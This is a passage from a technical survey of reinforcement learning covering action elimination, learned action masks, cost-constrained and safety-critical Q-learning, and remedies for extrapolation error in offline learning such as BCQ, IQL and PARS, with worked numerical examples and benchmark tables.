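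Ordinary Q-learning would eventually learn the same thing from rewards, but very slowly. An action that earns nothing and leaves the state unchanged wastes one step, so its value is lower than the best action's by only (1 − γ) times the state's value. The number of samples needed to detect this gap grows with (1 − γ)⁻⁵, which is 10¹⁰ when γ is 0.99.

The agent has a second network beside its DQN, and the last hidden layer of this network supplies a list of features φ(s) for each state. For every action a, a linear regression with weights θₐ predicts the signal from the features. The agent eliminates a in state s if

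θₐᵀφ(s) − √(β · φ(s)ᵀ Cₐ⁻¹ φ(s)) > ℓ

The first term is the predicted signal and the second is a margin of error. The matrix Cₐ is a small multiple of the identity plus the sum of φφᵀ over all the states where the agent has tried a, so the margin shrinks as the agent tries a in similar states. After n tries in the same state, the margin is at most √(β/n). The threshold ℓ is the highest average signal that a valid action may have. The experiments used β = 0.5 and ℓ = 0.6. If the predicted signal is 1, the agent then needs at most four failures in a state to eliminate the action, since √(0.5/4) ≈ 0.35 and 1 − 0.35 exceeds 0.6. An action the agent has never tried has a wide margin, so the agent keeps it available.

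Zahavy and colleagues assume fixed features in which the expected signal is linear. They prove that if β is large enough for the noise, then with probability at least 1 − δ the agent never eliminates a valid action and tries each invalid action at most 4β/(u − ℓ)² + 1 times in a state, where u is the lowest average signal of an invalid action. This bound stays finite without noise and grows logarithmically with time with noise. The update target takes its maximum over the remaining actions only, and a table of Q-values then converges to the optimal values of all valid actions, as long as the agent keeps visiting every state-action pair it has not eliminated. Until an infeasible action is eliminated, its inflated output still enters the target.

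The features of a deep network change during training, so the proof does not carry over directly. To work around this, the program periodically refits the regressions on a frozen copy of the features. *I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that* (2019), a later paper on learning from forbidden actions, points out that the signal changes the action set but not the Q-values, so an eliminated action keeps whatever Q-value it had.

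In one part of Zork, the agent had to reach a troll with 215 actions to choose from, of which 15 were necessary. The eliminating agent learned much faster than a plain DQN and about as well as an agent with a hand-picked list of 35 actions. Its advantage over the plain DQN was smaller on an easier quest, which both agents solved with about 200 actions. With about 300, the eliminating agent was clearly faster only when episodes were short. In the full game, it scored 39 of 350 points with a minimal list of 131 actions and 16 points with 1,227 actions. Earlier agents had scored 13.5 with about 150 actions and 8.8 with about 500. These scores average the best result of each of five runs, so typical play was worse.

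When researchers added randomness to the signal in a simulated grid, elimination lost its advantage over ordinary Q-learning only once the signal was almost pure noise.

### Deliberate optimism about untested actions

*Confessions of a Masked MDP* studies how few failures an agent can have in a simpler setting than Zork. Every state-action pair has a known feature vector φ(s, a), and the action is valid if the score φ(s, a)ᵀu is positive, where u is an unknown vector of length at most 1. Each attempt reveals the exact score. After an invalid attempt, the agent receives no further reward in that episode.

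The agent keeps the set of all vectors u that agree with the scores seen so far. A pair is certified valid if its score is positive for every u in the set, certified invalid if its score is always negative, and uncertified otherwise. In a constructed example with two features, the agent tries an action with features (1, 0) and sees a score of 0.3. The first component of u is then 0.3, and the second lies between −0.95 and 0.95. An action with features (1, 0.1) must score between 0.2 and 0.4, so it is certified valid although the agent has not tried it. An action with features (1, 1) could score anything from −0.65 to 1.25, so it stays uncertified. If an action with features (0, 1) then scores −0.5, the score of (1, 1) must be −0.2, and that action is certified invalid, also without being tried. With d features, a sensible agent makes at most d mistakes.

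The main optimistic algorithm finds the mask with the highest optimal value among those still possible, and follows the best policy under that mask. A variant reduces computation to one round of planning by treating every uncertified action as valid, but it can plan with a set of actions that no possible mask contains. For instance, if two doors have opposite scores, exactly one is valid, but the variant treats both as valid. By the argument from nested sets, the variant's computed value is at least as high as the main algorithm's, which is at least the true optimum.

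Reboul and colleagues measure the cost of learning by regret, the total return that the agent loses over T episodes compared with the best policy. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each episode has H steps. They prove that some problem with d features costs any algorithm at least

(H/4) · min(T, d − 1)

in its worst case, and that the optimistic algorithm never loses more than H · min(T, d). The two bounds differ by little more than a factor of 4. The hard problem is a room with d − 1 doors, only one of which opens. Each failure costs a whole episode and reveals nothing about the other doors. With 20 doors and H = 10, the agent fails 9.5 times on average and loses 95, between the bounds of 50 and 210. The analysis treats rewards and transitions as known. If the agent must learn those too, the cost of learning the mask is added to the ordinary cost of learning, provided that the ordinary learner's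 error bounds still hold while the mask is incomplete.

Optimism can waste episodes even in problems less severe than this. In a second example, one door again leads to the full return of H, and many others fail. But some doors lead to a long corridor that gives a reward of 1 per step. At its far end the agent can test the remaining doors, because the state-action pairs there have the same features as those at the entrance. The optimistic agent values every untested door at H and the corridor at no more than H − 1, so it never enters the corridor and keeps testing doors at the entrance, where each failure loses H. A failed test at the end of the corridor would still leave it with H − 2, a loss of 2. With H = 10 and ten bad doors left to rule out, the agent loses a total of 100 by testing at the entrance, compared with 20 at the end of the corridor.

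The agent here overestimates by design, and each error costs it one episode before the observed score removes it. The trouble is that a single inflated number decides both whether to test a door and where. The paper's second algorithm, λ-planning, separates the two. It plans with certified actions only, plus an option to test an uncertified action, which ends the plan and earns a fixed reward λ. The algorithm sets λ to the lowest value at which the plan is worth as much as the most optimistic forecast. This equals the smallest ratio, over all policies, of

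(optimistic value − reward collected before the test) / probability of reaching a test.

With H = 10, testing at the entrance gives (10 − 0)/1 = 10 and testing at the end of the corridor gives (10 − 8)/1 = 2, so the algorithm tests at the end of the corridor. Its expected regret is at most the sum, over episodes, of λ times the number of new directions of u settled in that episode, so tests with a smaller λ reduce this bound.

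In simulations on 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 5 actions, the two algorithms performed similarly when they started without a mask from a related task. Starting with one greatly reduced both algorithms' losses, and λ-planning then did better with all but the smallest number of features. Its advantage shrank as the tasks became less similar, because fewer actions were certified at the start.

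Requiring an exact score is a strong assumption. A robot whose gripper slips learns that the grasp failed, but not by how much, and the same grasp may work next time. Limiting mistakes to d is also not enough if each one injures somebody. The method therefore suits simulators and design software better than physical machines.

### Rules known, facts unknown

A designer often knows the rule for when an action is allowed but not whether its conditions hold in a given state. In Sudoku, a 1 may go into a cell only if there is no other 1 in its row or column. An agent that sees only a picture of the board cannot apply this rule until it can read the digits.

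Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent to interpret a picture of a board, using the outcomes of its own moves. The designer supplies a list of propositions ("cell (1,1) contains a 1"), the rules that any board must satisfy, and a precondition for each action. A network maps the picture to probabilities over complete descriptions of the board, and a logical circuit gives zero probability to any description that breaks the rules, such as one with two digits in the same cell. The agent takes the most probable description and masks the actions whose preconditions do not hold in it.

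The digits have no labels, and after each move the program records only whether the board violated the rules before or after it. The circuit adds up the probabilities of all descriptions in which the move's precondition holds, and training pushes this sum towards 1 for moves without a violation and towards 0 for the others. The agent can therefore learn about several moves from one bad move. In a test with a single recorded transition, the method lowered the probabilities of four related actions, while a comparison agent with a cost penalty lowered only the probability of the action it had seen.

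The experiments covered 16 tasks with five runs each. The table shows the final reward and the percentage of training episodes with at least one violation, for the largest version of each puzzle and for one of the four graph-colouring tasks. The soft mask is learned and makes risky actions less likely, while the third method uses knowledge of the constraints to reduce invalid actions.

| Task | Learned logical mask | Learned soft mask | Constraint knowledge | Plain PPO |
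|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 5 × 5 | 2.7 (4.3%) | −3.3 (18.3%) | −0.5 (94.9%) | −5.2 (100%) |
| Ten queens | 1.0 (1.5%) | −1.6 (98.2%) | −0.8 (100%) | −0.6 (100%) |
| Graph colouring, graph 4 | 1.0 (0.2%) | −2.1 (11.2%) | 0.3 (85.4%) | −2.3 (100%) |
| Sudoku from pictures, 5 × 5 | 0.8 (2.5%) | −1.4 (53.7%) | −2.9 (88.5%) | −2.2 (100%) |

Across all 16 tasks, the new method's violation rate ranged from 0.1% to 6.1%. Violations were most common early in training, before the network had learned to recognize the state of the board. When Han and colleagues replaced the circuit with an ordinary network, performance became highly unstable, so the circuit's logical structure matters. Plain PPO had no access to the rules, which accounts for much of the gap in the last column.

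The circuit guarantees that a description is possible, but the description may not match the picture. A misread digit can both allow a forbidden move and remove a good one. The rules also have to be complete and correct, and the paper leaves unknown or mistaken rules to future work. The circuit can grow exponentially with the number of propositions and constraints, although the program has to build it only once. The 5 × 5 picture puzzle already needed 125 propositions and 782 clauses. The method masks a PPO policy, so the experiments do not show how the mask's errors would affect a Q-learning target.

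### Removing actions that duplicate others

*No Prior Mask* removes an action if another action has nearly the same effect, and it needs neither rules nor a failure signal to do so. In a grid world, "pick up" has the same effect as waiting when no object lies in front of the agent. The method then puts the two actions in one cluster and keeps only one of them, which can be either.

The measure of similarity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of next states after the two actions, which is zero if they are identical. Comparing distributions over images directly would be expensive, so the program trains a network to guess which action the agent took from the states before and after. By Bayes' rule,

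P(a | s, s′) / π(a | s) = P(s′ | s, a) / P(s′ | s)

where π is the policy that collected the data. Taking logarithms for two actions and subtracting cancels the term P(s′ | s), and the average of what remains over the next states of the first action is the divergence. If two actions always lead to the same place, the network cannot tell them apart and the result is zero.

Merging actions whose divergence is below ε changes the value of any policy by at most γ · r_max · √(2ε) / (1 − γ)², where r_max is the largest reward. With γ = 0.9, r_max = 1 and ε = 0.05, the low end of the range the paper recommends, the bound is 28, which is uninformative because no return can exceed 10. Guaranteeing a loss below 1 would require an ε of about 0.00006. The evidence for thresholds from 0.05 to 0.5 is empirical, as the method worked well with them in the experiments.

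One test in a four-room grid included up to 32 copies of the action "move right". As the number of copies grew, a plain DQN learned more slowly or failed, while the masked agent still learned quickly. The bias of the maximum may explain this. The copies have equal true values, which is the worst case in Thrun and Schwartz's formula, so with independent errors the highest estimate among 32 copies would be too high by 0.94e. The mask is learned from data without rewards, and a mask learned while the agent was looking for a green box also worked when it had to find a red ball.

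The method assumes that the reward depends only on the state. If a failed "pick up" uses energy and waiting does not, merging the two actions may remove the one that uses no energy. The mask also does not account for safety. A car that turns ends up in the same place whether or not it signals, so if the state does not record the signal, the program may keep the unsafe version.

### Limits on a learned cost

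Safety rules often take the form of a budget. The designer defines a cost for each step, such as 1 for a collision, and allows an action only if its expected future cost is below the budget. The agent learns this expected cost with a second Q-function and builds its mask from the estimates. If the estimate for an unsafe action is too low, the mask can allow that action.

In a constructed example, ten actions each have a true cost of 0.12 and the limit is 0.10, so the correct set is empty. The estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation 0.03. An action passes if its error is below −0.02, which happens with probability 0.25. At least one of the ten passes with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁰ = 0.94. The estimates of the actions that pass average 0.082, about a third below their true cost.

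Each cost estimate here is unbiased, so averaging the errors over all ten actions would not reveal a problem. The filter creates the bias by selecting actions whose costs are underestimated, just as the maximum selects actions whose rewards are overestimated. The chance that at least one action passes rises with the number of actions, from 0.44 with two to almost 1 with fifty. The reward Q-function is then used to choose among the actions that passed, and its estimates of their rewards may be entirely accurate.

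A safety margin reduces the problem but also rejects safe actions. If the designer requires the estimate to be two standard deviations below the limit, the threshold falls to 0.04 and the chance that any of the ten unsafe actions passes drops to about 4%. But a safe action with a true cost of 0.06 now fails the test three times out of four. Adding a second cost estimate from independent data rejects fewer safe actions. If an action must pass both tests at the original limit, the chance that at least one unsafe action passes falls from 94% to 48%. Neither method helps much if the estimates share a large error.

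**Constraints-penalized Q-learning** learns from fixed data and adds a training term that raises the estimated cost of actions unlike those in the data. The update target for the reward then includes a next action's value only if its estimated cost is within the limit, and otherwise uses zero. As with any mask that writes zeros, this is safe only if returns are never negative. The raised estimate is an upper bound on the true cost only if the increase exceeds the estimation error, which can't be checked with data that lack the action. The term also doesn't raise the estimates for actions that are common in the data, so if all ten actions in the example were common, the filter would still pass an unsafe one 94% of the time.

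### Tracking the worst future margin

A limit on expected cost can allow actions that the designer wants to forbid, even if the cost is estimated perfectly. An action with a 1% chance of a crash that costs 5 has an expected cost of 0.05, which is within a limit of 0.10. Safety Bellman operators replace the sum of costs with the lowest safety margin along the future path. The designer supplies this margin, g(s), which is negative in a failure state and otherwise measures the distance from failure. If the margins along a path are 3, 1, −2 and 4, their sum is positive, at 6, but the path is unsafe because the minimum is −2.

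Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, learn such a value for the agent's current policy while an adversary disturbs its movements:

S(s, a, d) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ · min{ g(s), E[ S(s′, a′, d′) ] }

Here d is the disturbance, a′ is the policy's next action, and d′ is the adversary's reply. Like the ordinary update, this one is a contraction with factor γ for a fixed policy, so repeated updates converge to a single answer.

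The discount makes the update a contraction, but it can also give a positive value to a state from which failure is certain. On the path above, with γ = 0.9 and the final margin of 4 continuing forever, the value is −2 at the failure, −1.7 one step earlier and −1.23 in the state with margin 3. If the agent spends five steps at margin 3 instead of one, the value at the start is +0.22, although failure is still certain. With γ = 0.99, it takes 51 such steps for the value to become positive. Rao and colleagues therefore treat a non-negative value as safe only in the limit where γ approaches 1. The update also averages over random next states, so good outcomes can mask a small chance of failure. They handle this in their proof by assuming that the learned safety value is negative for every action that might leave the set of states from which the agent can stay safe.

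The paper then uses S as a ceiling on the task value:

Q(s, a, d) = (1 − γ) min{ r, g(s) } + γ · min{ r + E[ max_{a′} min_{d′} Q(s′, a′, d′) ], S(s, a, d) }

With γ = 0.99, an action with a task return of 50 and a safety value of −2 gets a Q-value of about −2, while a safe action with a task return of 20 and a safety value of 30 gets a Q-value of just under 20. No reward, however large, can make up for a negative safety value, whereas a large enough reward can outweigh a fixed penalty. However, the Q-values of unsafe actions are no longer returns, so a program that uses them to predict reward will get wrong predictions.

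The ceiling can also make a safe action look worse than it is. If the safety value of the second action were 5, its Q-value would fall to about 5, below that of a less rewarding action that is worth 10 and has a high safety value. The designer prevents this by multiplying g by a large constant. In theory, the constant should be at least (2 − γ) r_max / ((1 − γ) δ), where δ is the smallest safety value that any of the safe policies has in the states it must protect. With γ = 0.99, r_max = 1 and δ = 0.1, this minimum is 1,010. A constant that large can make training unstable, so in practice the researchers raise it only as far as they can while keeping training stable.

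The safety value S depends on the policy, which depends on Q, so the contraction argument does not cover the two updates together, just as it did not cover the limit on lane changes. In the proof, S therefore learns on a faster schedule than Q. If the values are stored in tables and learning starts close to a safe solution, among other assumptions, the two updates converge to the highest return that any safe policy can achieve. The paper acknowledges that the strict guarantee does not hold with neural networks.

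The tests covered 11 simulated robot tasks with a trained adversary, using five training runs per task and 300 evaluation episodes per run. The new agent's average cost per episode never exceeded 0.03. On the one-legged hopper it earned a return of 3,267, while a separate safety filter that intervened only near the boundary had no violations but earned 1,170. Methods that limit expected cost gave inconsistent results. One averaged a cost of 153 on a running task, with very large variation between runs, but on the two-legged walker it earned 3,963 at an average cost of 0.25, compared with the new agent's return of 2,870. These costs were measured after training, and the agent had to learn its safety values from data that included unsafe states. It also needs a margin that the designer can specify and full knowledge of the current state, both of which are hard to obtain outside a simulator.

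## Training on fixed data that lacks some allowed actions

Even with a correct mask, an agent can overestimate the value of an allowed action that is missing from its data. Many agents must learn offline, from fixed records, because experiments with real patients, vehicles or machines would be slow, expensive or dangerous.

### Why the error persists

In a hypothetical example, a driver at junction s′ can legally take either the main road, which ends the journey with a reward of 5, or a side street, which ends it with a reward of 2. Every recorded driver took the main road. The network correctly outputs 5 for the main road but 7 for the side street. With γ = 0.9 and no immediate reward, the update target for the action that leads to s′ is 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, when it should be 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

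An agent that learns online takes the side street on its next visit, because its value of 7 is the highest, and receives 2. If the update moves the side street's value halfway towards this result, that value falls to 4.5. The main road now has the highest value, and the target for the previous action drops to the correct 4.5. An offline learner never receives the 2, so it computes the same target of 6.3 however often it goes through the records.

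An exact feasibility mask does not help, because the side street is in A(s′). Removing it would require knowing that it is slow, which cannot be learned from the records. Double Q-learning does not help either if both estimators lack data on that street.

The error can also grow with each round of training. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the only recorded action in a state gives a reward of 1 and returns to the same state, so its true value is 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. Suppose also that an unseen action shares most of its weights with the recorded one, and its estimated value is always 1.2 times as high. Each round then replaces the recorded action's estimated value Q with 1 + 0.9 × 1.2Q = 1 + 1.08Q, so the estimate grows without limit. Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, call this a vicious loop and prove that ordinary gradient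 descent can diverge in this way.

### Extrapolation error

The term "extrapolation error" comes from Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. It refers to unrealistic value estimates for state-action pairs that the data do not contain. They trace it to three related causes:

- The data contain nothing close to the action that the update target uses.
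- The recorded outcomes of an action are too few to show how likely each next state is.
- Training gives most weight to the pairs that are common in the data, which may not be the pairs that the new policy visits.

They demonstrated the problem with a simulated one-legged robot and DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions. In each of three experiments, a DDPG agent learned from another agent's records without acting itself. The first experiment used every transition from a million steps of training, with strong random noise added to the actions to vary the data. In the second, two agents trained side by side on identical records, but only one chose the actions. The third used a million transitions from a fully trained expert.

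In all three experiments, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The second experiment is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and the same data. The data-collecting agent's value estimates stayed stable, while the offline agent performed far worse in every trial. When trained on expert data, the offline agent soon preferred actions that the expert had not taken, and it failed to learn the task.

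Fujimoto, Meger and Precup prove that when Q-values are stored in a table, Q-learning on fixed data finds the optimal values of a different decision problem. In that problem, the transition probabilities are the frequencies in the data, and any unrecorded action ends the episode with a reward equal to its starting value in the table. Starting the table at zero therefore makes the learned policy prefer recorded actions if all rewards are positive, while starting it at 100 may make the policy prefer unrecorded ones. The values of unrecorded actions are harder to control with a neural network, because its outputs for them change throughout training.

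Extrapolation error also occurs in online learning. In *For SALE*, Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues (2023) noticed it after giving the value function a much larger learned description of each state and action. The agent's score dropped sharply whenever its value estimates jumped. They solved this by clipping the next-state value in the update target to the range of values that the network assigns to recorded pairs. Clipping prevents runaway growth in the estimates until new experience corrects the error. An offline agent gathers no new experience, so the error remains, and an unseen action in a poor state can still receive the highest value assigned to any recorded pair.

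### Restricting the maximum to supported actions

The most direct remedy is to let the update target use only actions that the data support. For a table, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup change the Q-learning update to

The update is Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ], where the maximum is over the actions a′ recorded in s′.

This rule provably finds the best policy that uses only recorded actions, provided that transitions are deterministic and every next state that does not end the episode has at least one recorded action. From any recorded state, this policy does at least as well as the one that collected the data.

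When outcomes are random, the learner can still overestimate a recorded action. Suppose an action gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, so its true value is 1. If the data contain a single attempt and it succeeded, the learner values the action at 10, and the restriction to recorded actions does not exclude it. Taking the maximum over actions tends to select such lucky records, just as it tends to select positive estimation errors.

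Continuous actions almost never repeat exactly, so the deep version, batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), looks for similar actions instead:

1. Train a generative model to produce actions like those recorded in a given state.
2. Draw n candidate actions from the model for the next state.
3. Let another network adjust each candidate by at most Φ.
4. Value each candidate with two Q-networks, giving more weight to the lower value.
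5. Use the highest of these values in the update target.

If n is 1 and Φ is 0, BCQ imitates the data. As n and Φ increase, it approaches ordinary Q-learning, so these two settings control how far it can depart from the data. BCQ matched or outperformed the policy that collected the data in all three original experiments and in a fourth, where an expert acted at random 30% of the time and with added noise otherwise. Plain imitation did better than BCQ on the pure expert data.

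**A mask from action frequencies.** With a discrete list of actions, a second network can learn how often the data contain each action. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *β-DQN*, train a network β(a | s) to predict which action the agent took in each recorded state. The update target then ignores actions whose predicted probability is at or below a threshold ε:

y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over actions a′ for which β(a′ | s′) > ε.

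They prove that, when values are stored in a table, this update converges to a unique set of values on the explored state-action pairs. These are the optimal values for an agent restricted to the supported actions. If every action passes the threshold in every state, these values equal Q⋆. The proof uses the contraction argument for a masked update, with the supported actions in place of A(s′).

The theorem does not guarantee that the result is close to Q⋆, since removing allowed actions can lower the value by any amount. The proof treats β as fixed and uses the true transition probabilities, while a learner with fixed data has only the recorded frequencies. It does not cover deep networks, and it requires at least one action in every state to pass the threshold. Zhang, Bai and colleagues use ε = 0.05, which would remove every action in a state with 20 equally common ones. A threshold relative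 to the most common allowed action, such as one tenth of its probability, always leaves at least one action.

An offline learner should take the maximum only over actions that are both allowed in A(s) and supported by the data, and apply the same restriction when it acts. The support mask's threshold normally excludes infeasible actions, because nobody could carry them out, but it can admit unsafe ones. For example, a log of real driving may contain many drivers who ran red lights.

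β-DQN itself learns online and uses the two masks differently. Some of its policies deliberately choose actions with high Q-values that the mask would remove, because trying them corrects their values. In ten runs per task, it raised the average success rate in six small grid worlds from 0.49 with a plain DQN to 0.83, and the average return in five simplified Atari games from 36.4 to 52.4. These gains come from better exploration, which an offline agent cannot do. However, in one of the games, a simplified Space Invaders, the greedy choice did much better with the mask than without it, which suggests that the network still overrated many little-explored actions.

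### Leaving unseen actions out of the target

The learner can also avoid taking a maximum during training. Gulcehre and colleagues train their Q-function with SARSA, whose targets use only recorded actions, so it estimates the recorded policy's returns. The agent chooses the highest-valued action only after training, which improves on the recorded policy once instead of at every update. Errors for unseen actions cannot spread through the targets, but the final choice still compares all the outputs and can select an action whose value is overestimated.

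They therefore add a ranking term to the loss. If the data show action a in state s, the term is

Σ max( Q(s, b) − Q(s, a) + ν, 0 )², summed over all other actions b.

The ranking term is zero when the recorded action's value exceeds every other action's value by at least ν. Otherwise, training raises the recorded action's value and lowers the others. Successful episodes get more weight, so the ranking does not simply reproduce poor choices in the data. Gulcehre and colleagues report that the complete method reduced overestimation by orders of magnitude and outperformed other offline methods on recorded Atari games.

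Implicit Q-learning (IQL) uses only recorded actions and tries to approximate the maximum of their values. As *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) explains, IQL trains a state value V(s) with an asymmetric squared error and uses r + γV(s′) as the target for Q. Suppose the data contain two equally common actions worth 5 and 8, and the loss gives nine times as much weight to values above V as to values below it. V then settles where 0.9 × (8 − V) = 0.1 × (V − 5), which is 7.7, compared with an ordinary average of 6.5. IQL gets close to the better action's value without evaluating any unseen action.

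### Penalties beyond the range of the data

A third approach lowers the estimates for unseen actions. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a training term that pushes down the Q-values of actions unlike the data and pushes up those of recorded actions. The same 2025 paper argues that unseen actions do not all need the same treatment. Its algorithm, PARS, is for continuous actions whose limits are the same in every state, such as motor commands between −1 and 1. "Infeasible" here means outside these limits.

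**Inside and outside the data.** An unseen action in a given state can lie inside or outside the smallest convex region that contains all the recorded actions for that state. The network has data on both sides of an action inside the region, but the data are all on one side of an action outside it. If the recorded commands range from −0.6 to −0.2 and from 0.1 to 0.5, the command 0 is inside the region and 0.9 is outside.

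Actions outside the range of the data are more dangerous because networks built from rectified linear units, a common type, tend to extrapolate in a straight line. If the value rises with the command and reaches 6 at 0.5, with a slope of 2, the network will predict about 7 at the limit of 1, whether or not stronger commands help.

To test for this, the researchers trained Q-functions with SARSA on four datasets and then trained a policy to choose the actions with the highest predicted values. The recorded actions averaged 0.62 to 0.84 of the maximum possible length, while the chosen actions averaged 0.95 to 0.99, so almost all the chosen actions were at the edge of the feasible region. Because SARSA does not use a maximum in its targets, repeated bootstrapping from overrated actions cannot explain this result. Extrapolation is enough to distort the final choice of actions, even if the learner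 has avoided unseen actions throughout training.

PARS penalizes commands far outside the feasible limits by adding artificial training examples of them and training their Q-values towards the lowest possible return, r_min / (1 − γ). When the limits are −1 and 1, it draws each component of such a command with a magnitude between 100 and 200, or between 1,000 and 2,000. The target is chosen in advance, so nobody has to carry out these commands. Thrun and Schwartz intended their artificial examples for regions with little data, whereas PARS places them outside the range of possible actions.

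Because the gap is large, the penalty barely changes the values of feasible actions. If the lowest return is 0 and the network drew a straight line from the value of 6 at 0.5 to a value of 0 at 100, it would predict 5.97 at 1. The predicted values now fall beyond the data instead of rising, so the maximum stays within the data. Performance fell when the researchers placed the penalised actions closer to the limits.

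PARS does not replace a state-dependent mask. If a state allows only commands up to 0.7, PARS does not penalise 0.8, because 0.8 is still within the fixed limits. Penalising 0.8 would put artificially low values right beside allowed actions, where the experiment suggests they do harm.

**Layer normalisation and reward scaling.** Layer normalisation rescales the values in a hidden layer to a standard mean and spread, which limits how large the network's output can become. Layer normalisation alone left the chosen actions just as close to the edge, so PARS also multiplies every reward by a large constant. In an exact table of Q-values, this would multiply every value by the same number and leave the ranking unchanged.

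In a network, the scale matters because outputs start near zero and training raises them towards the targets. An update for a recorded action also raises the outputs for actions that the network represents similarly. If layer normalisation keeps the network from just enlarging its hidden values, larger targets force it to distinguish more finely between actions, so the outputs for actions outside the data rise less.

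The researchers illustrated this with a cone-shaped function, sampled only within a radius of 0.5. Without layer normalisation, predictions outside the sampled disc were far too high. Layer normalisation lowered these predictions, and multiplying the function by 100 lowered them further relative to those inside the disc. The cone's formula rises with distance, so if it also holds outside the disc, low predictions there are underestimates. PARS accepts such errors because samples from inside the disc cannot establish whether the function keeps rising.

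Starting outputs near zero helps only when the targets are positive. If every return is negative, an unseen action whose output stays near zero looks better than every recorded one. One proposed fix is to adjust the rewards so that they are positive overall. But adding the same positive constant to every reward is risky if episodes can end early, because it makes longer episodes more attractive.

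**Benchmark results.** The researchers tested PARS on 28 datasets from D4RL, a standard collection for offline learning. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze. The Adroit tasks involve a robotic hand, and the MuJoCo tasks involve running and hopping. The table gives average scores, scaled so that random behaviour scores about 0 and an expert about 100. PARS builds on TD3+BC, which keeps its policy close to the recorded actions. ReBRAC is a later refinement of TD3+BC, and SAC-N takes the minimum over many Q-networks.

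| Method | AntMaze | Adroit | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 20.5 | 64.7 | 58.2 |
| CQL | 40.8 | 54.0 | 60.8 |
| IQL | 50.7 | 69.3 | 59.9 |
| SAC-N | 0.0 | 22.0 | 76.3 |
| ReBRAC | 60.6 | 75.0 | 71.0 |
| PARS | 81.6 | 79.9 | 77.3 |

PARS's advantage over general-purpose offline methods is clearest in the largest mazes, where it scored 66.4 and 51.4 on two datasets and none of the ten compared scored above 22.4. It led on only the first dataset against an earlier method designed for reaching goals, which scored 56.6 and 54.6. In the MuJoCo tasks, PARS leads SAC-N by only one point. SAC-N's score of zero in AntMaze fits the earlier finding that a minimum over several networks cannot remove an error they share. The comparison slightly favours PARS, since the researchers chose among about ten settings of its parameters, while most of the other scores come from earlier publications. PARS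 also uses 4 to 10 Q-networks.

Further tests separated the effects of the components. The penalty helped less as the reward scale increased, layer normalisation made larger scales beneficial, and the combination did best. Adding reward scaling and layer normalisation to IQL raised its score in one of the largest mazes from 13.3 to 36.6, and adding the penalty as well raised it only to 37.3. This small further gain is expected if the penalty works by correcting the values of unseen actions, because IQL never uses those values.

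### A pessimistic choice of the next action

A 2026 method changes which action the update target evaluates. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use two Q-networks and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. For each action, they compute a cautious value, the average of the two estimates minus half their difference. The procedure for each update is:

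1. Take the action that the current policy proposes in the next state.
2. Move it a limited distance in the direction in which the cautious value rises fastest.
3. Use the value of the moved action in the update target.

The average of two numbers minus half their difference is the lower of the two, so the cautious value is the same quantity that clipped double Q-learning uses. The method is new in using this value to choose a more reliable action, not only to value the proposed one. The permitted distance shrinks to zero during training.

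They added this step to TD3+BC and to Diffusion-QL, a stronger method, and ran each version ten times. Diffusion-QL's average score rose from 69.6 to 79.7 on six AntMaze tasks, but only from 87.9 to 90.1 on nine running and hopping tasks. TD3+BC improved much more in some mazes, for example from 0.2 to 65.2 on one of the large ones, although it started very low. On NeoRL-2, a benchmark that includes practical difficulties such as delays, its total score over seven tasks rose by 3.8%, although its score fell on one of them.

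Zhang, Huang and Zhang also measured the gap between predicted values and the returns the agents obtained from 1,000 randomly chosen states. On one running dataset, the gap was 133 with TD3+BC, 36 with CQL and 17 with their method. In a large maze, it was 111, 66 and 64 respectively. Their method improves the estimates but leaves large errors in the mazes. It also relies entirely on disagreement between its two networks, so it will not avoid an unseen action that both overrate by the same amount.

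### When a good action is rare

Every remedy that distrusts unseen actions can also reject good ones. In a constructed example, the data contain 1,000 decisions in one state. In 970 of them the agent took a common action worth 5, and in the other 30 it took a rare action worth 8. The methods treat the rare action very differently:

- A support mask with a threshold of 0.05 removes it, because its frequency is 0.03. The state's value in the update target is then 5 instead of 8.
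- IQL, with the same nine-to-one weighting as before, gives the state a value of 5.65.
- BCQ finds the rare action only if its generative model proposes it. If the model reproduces the recorded frequencies, 10 candidates include the rare action in 26% of cases and 100 candidates in 95%.
- The ranking term of Gulcehre and colleagues, without the extra weight for successful episodes, would place the common action 0.94ν above the rare one, whatever their returns.

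Gulcehre and colleagues acknowledge this preference for frequent actions and weight the records by success to counter it. Their formula gives an episode with a return of 8 about 400 times the weight of one with a return of 5, which is enough to reverse the ranking here. But an episode that got a return of 8 by luck would receive the same weight.

A frequency threshold treats a rare action as if nothing were known about it. If individual returns have a standard deviation of 2, the average of 30 records has a standard error of 0.37. Two standard errors below its average of 8, the rare action is still worth 7.3, well above the common action's 5. With a single record, the same calculation gives 4, and preferring the common action would be reasonable. Where similar states recur often enough to count, the builder should set the threshold on the number of relevant records instead of their share.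 With images or many sensor readings, no two states are identical, and the count depends on which states the network treats as similar.

An action with no records is harder to judge. If the best command lies between two groups of recorded ones, a method that only reproduces recorded actions will never choose it. PARS deliberately allows such commands, since its penalty acts mainly on commands beyond the range of the data. This is a reasonable risk where the value changes smoothly between the two groups, but not where the commands in between are missing because they are bad. For example, drivers may pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but no record shows anyone steering straight at it.

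If some experimentation is acceptable, the agent can start from a cautious policy and then test its estimates. After 300,000 steps of additional online training, PARS's scores in the two largest mazes rose from 66.4 to 86.5 and from 51.4 to 86.4. Removing the penalty during this phase made learning unstable, so the agent still needed some caution while it collected the missing data.

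## Convergence and error bounds with deep networks

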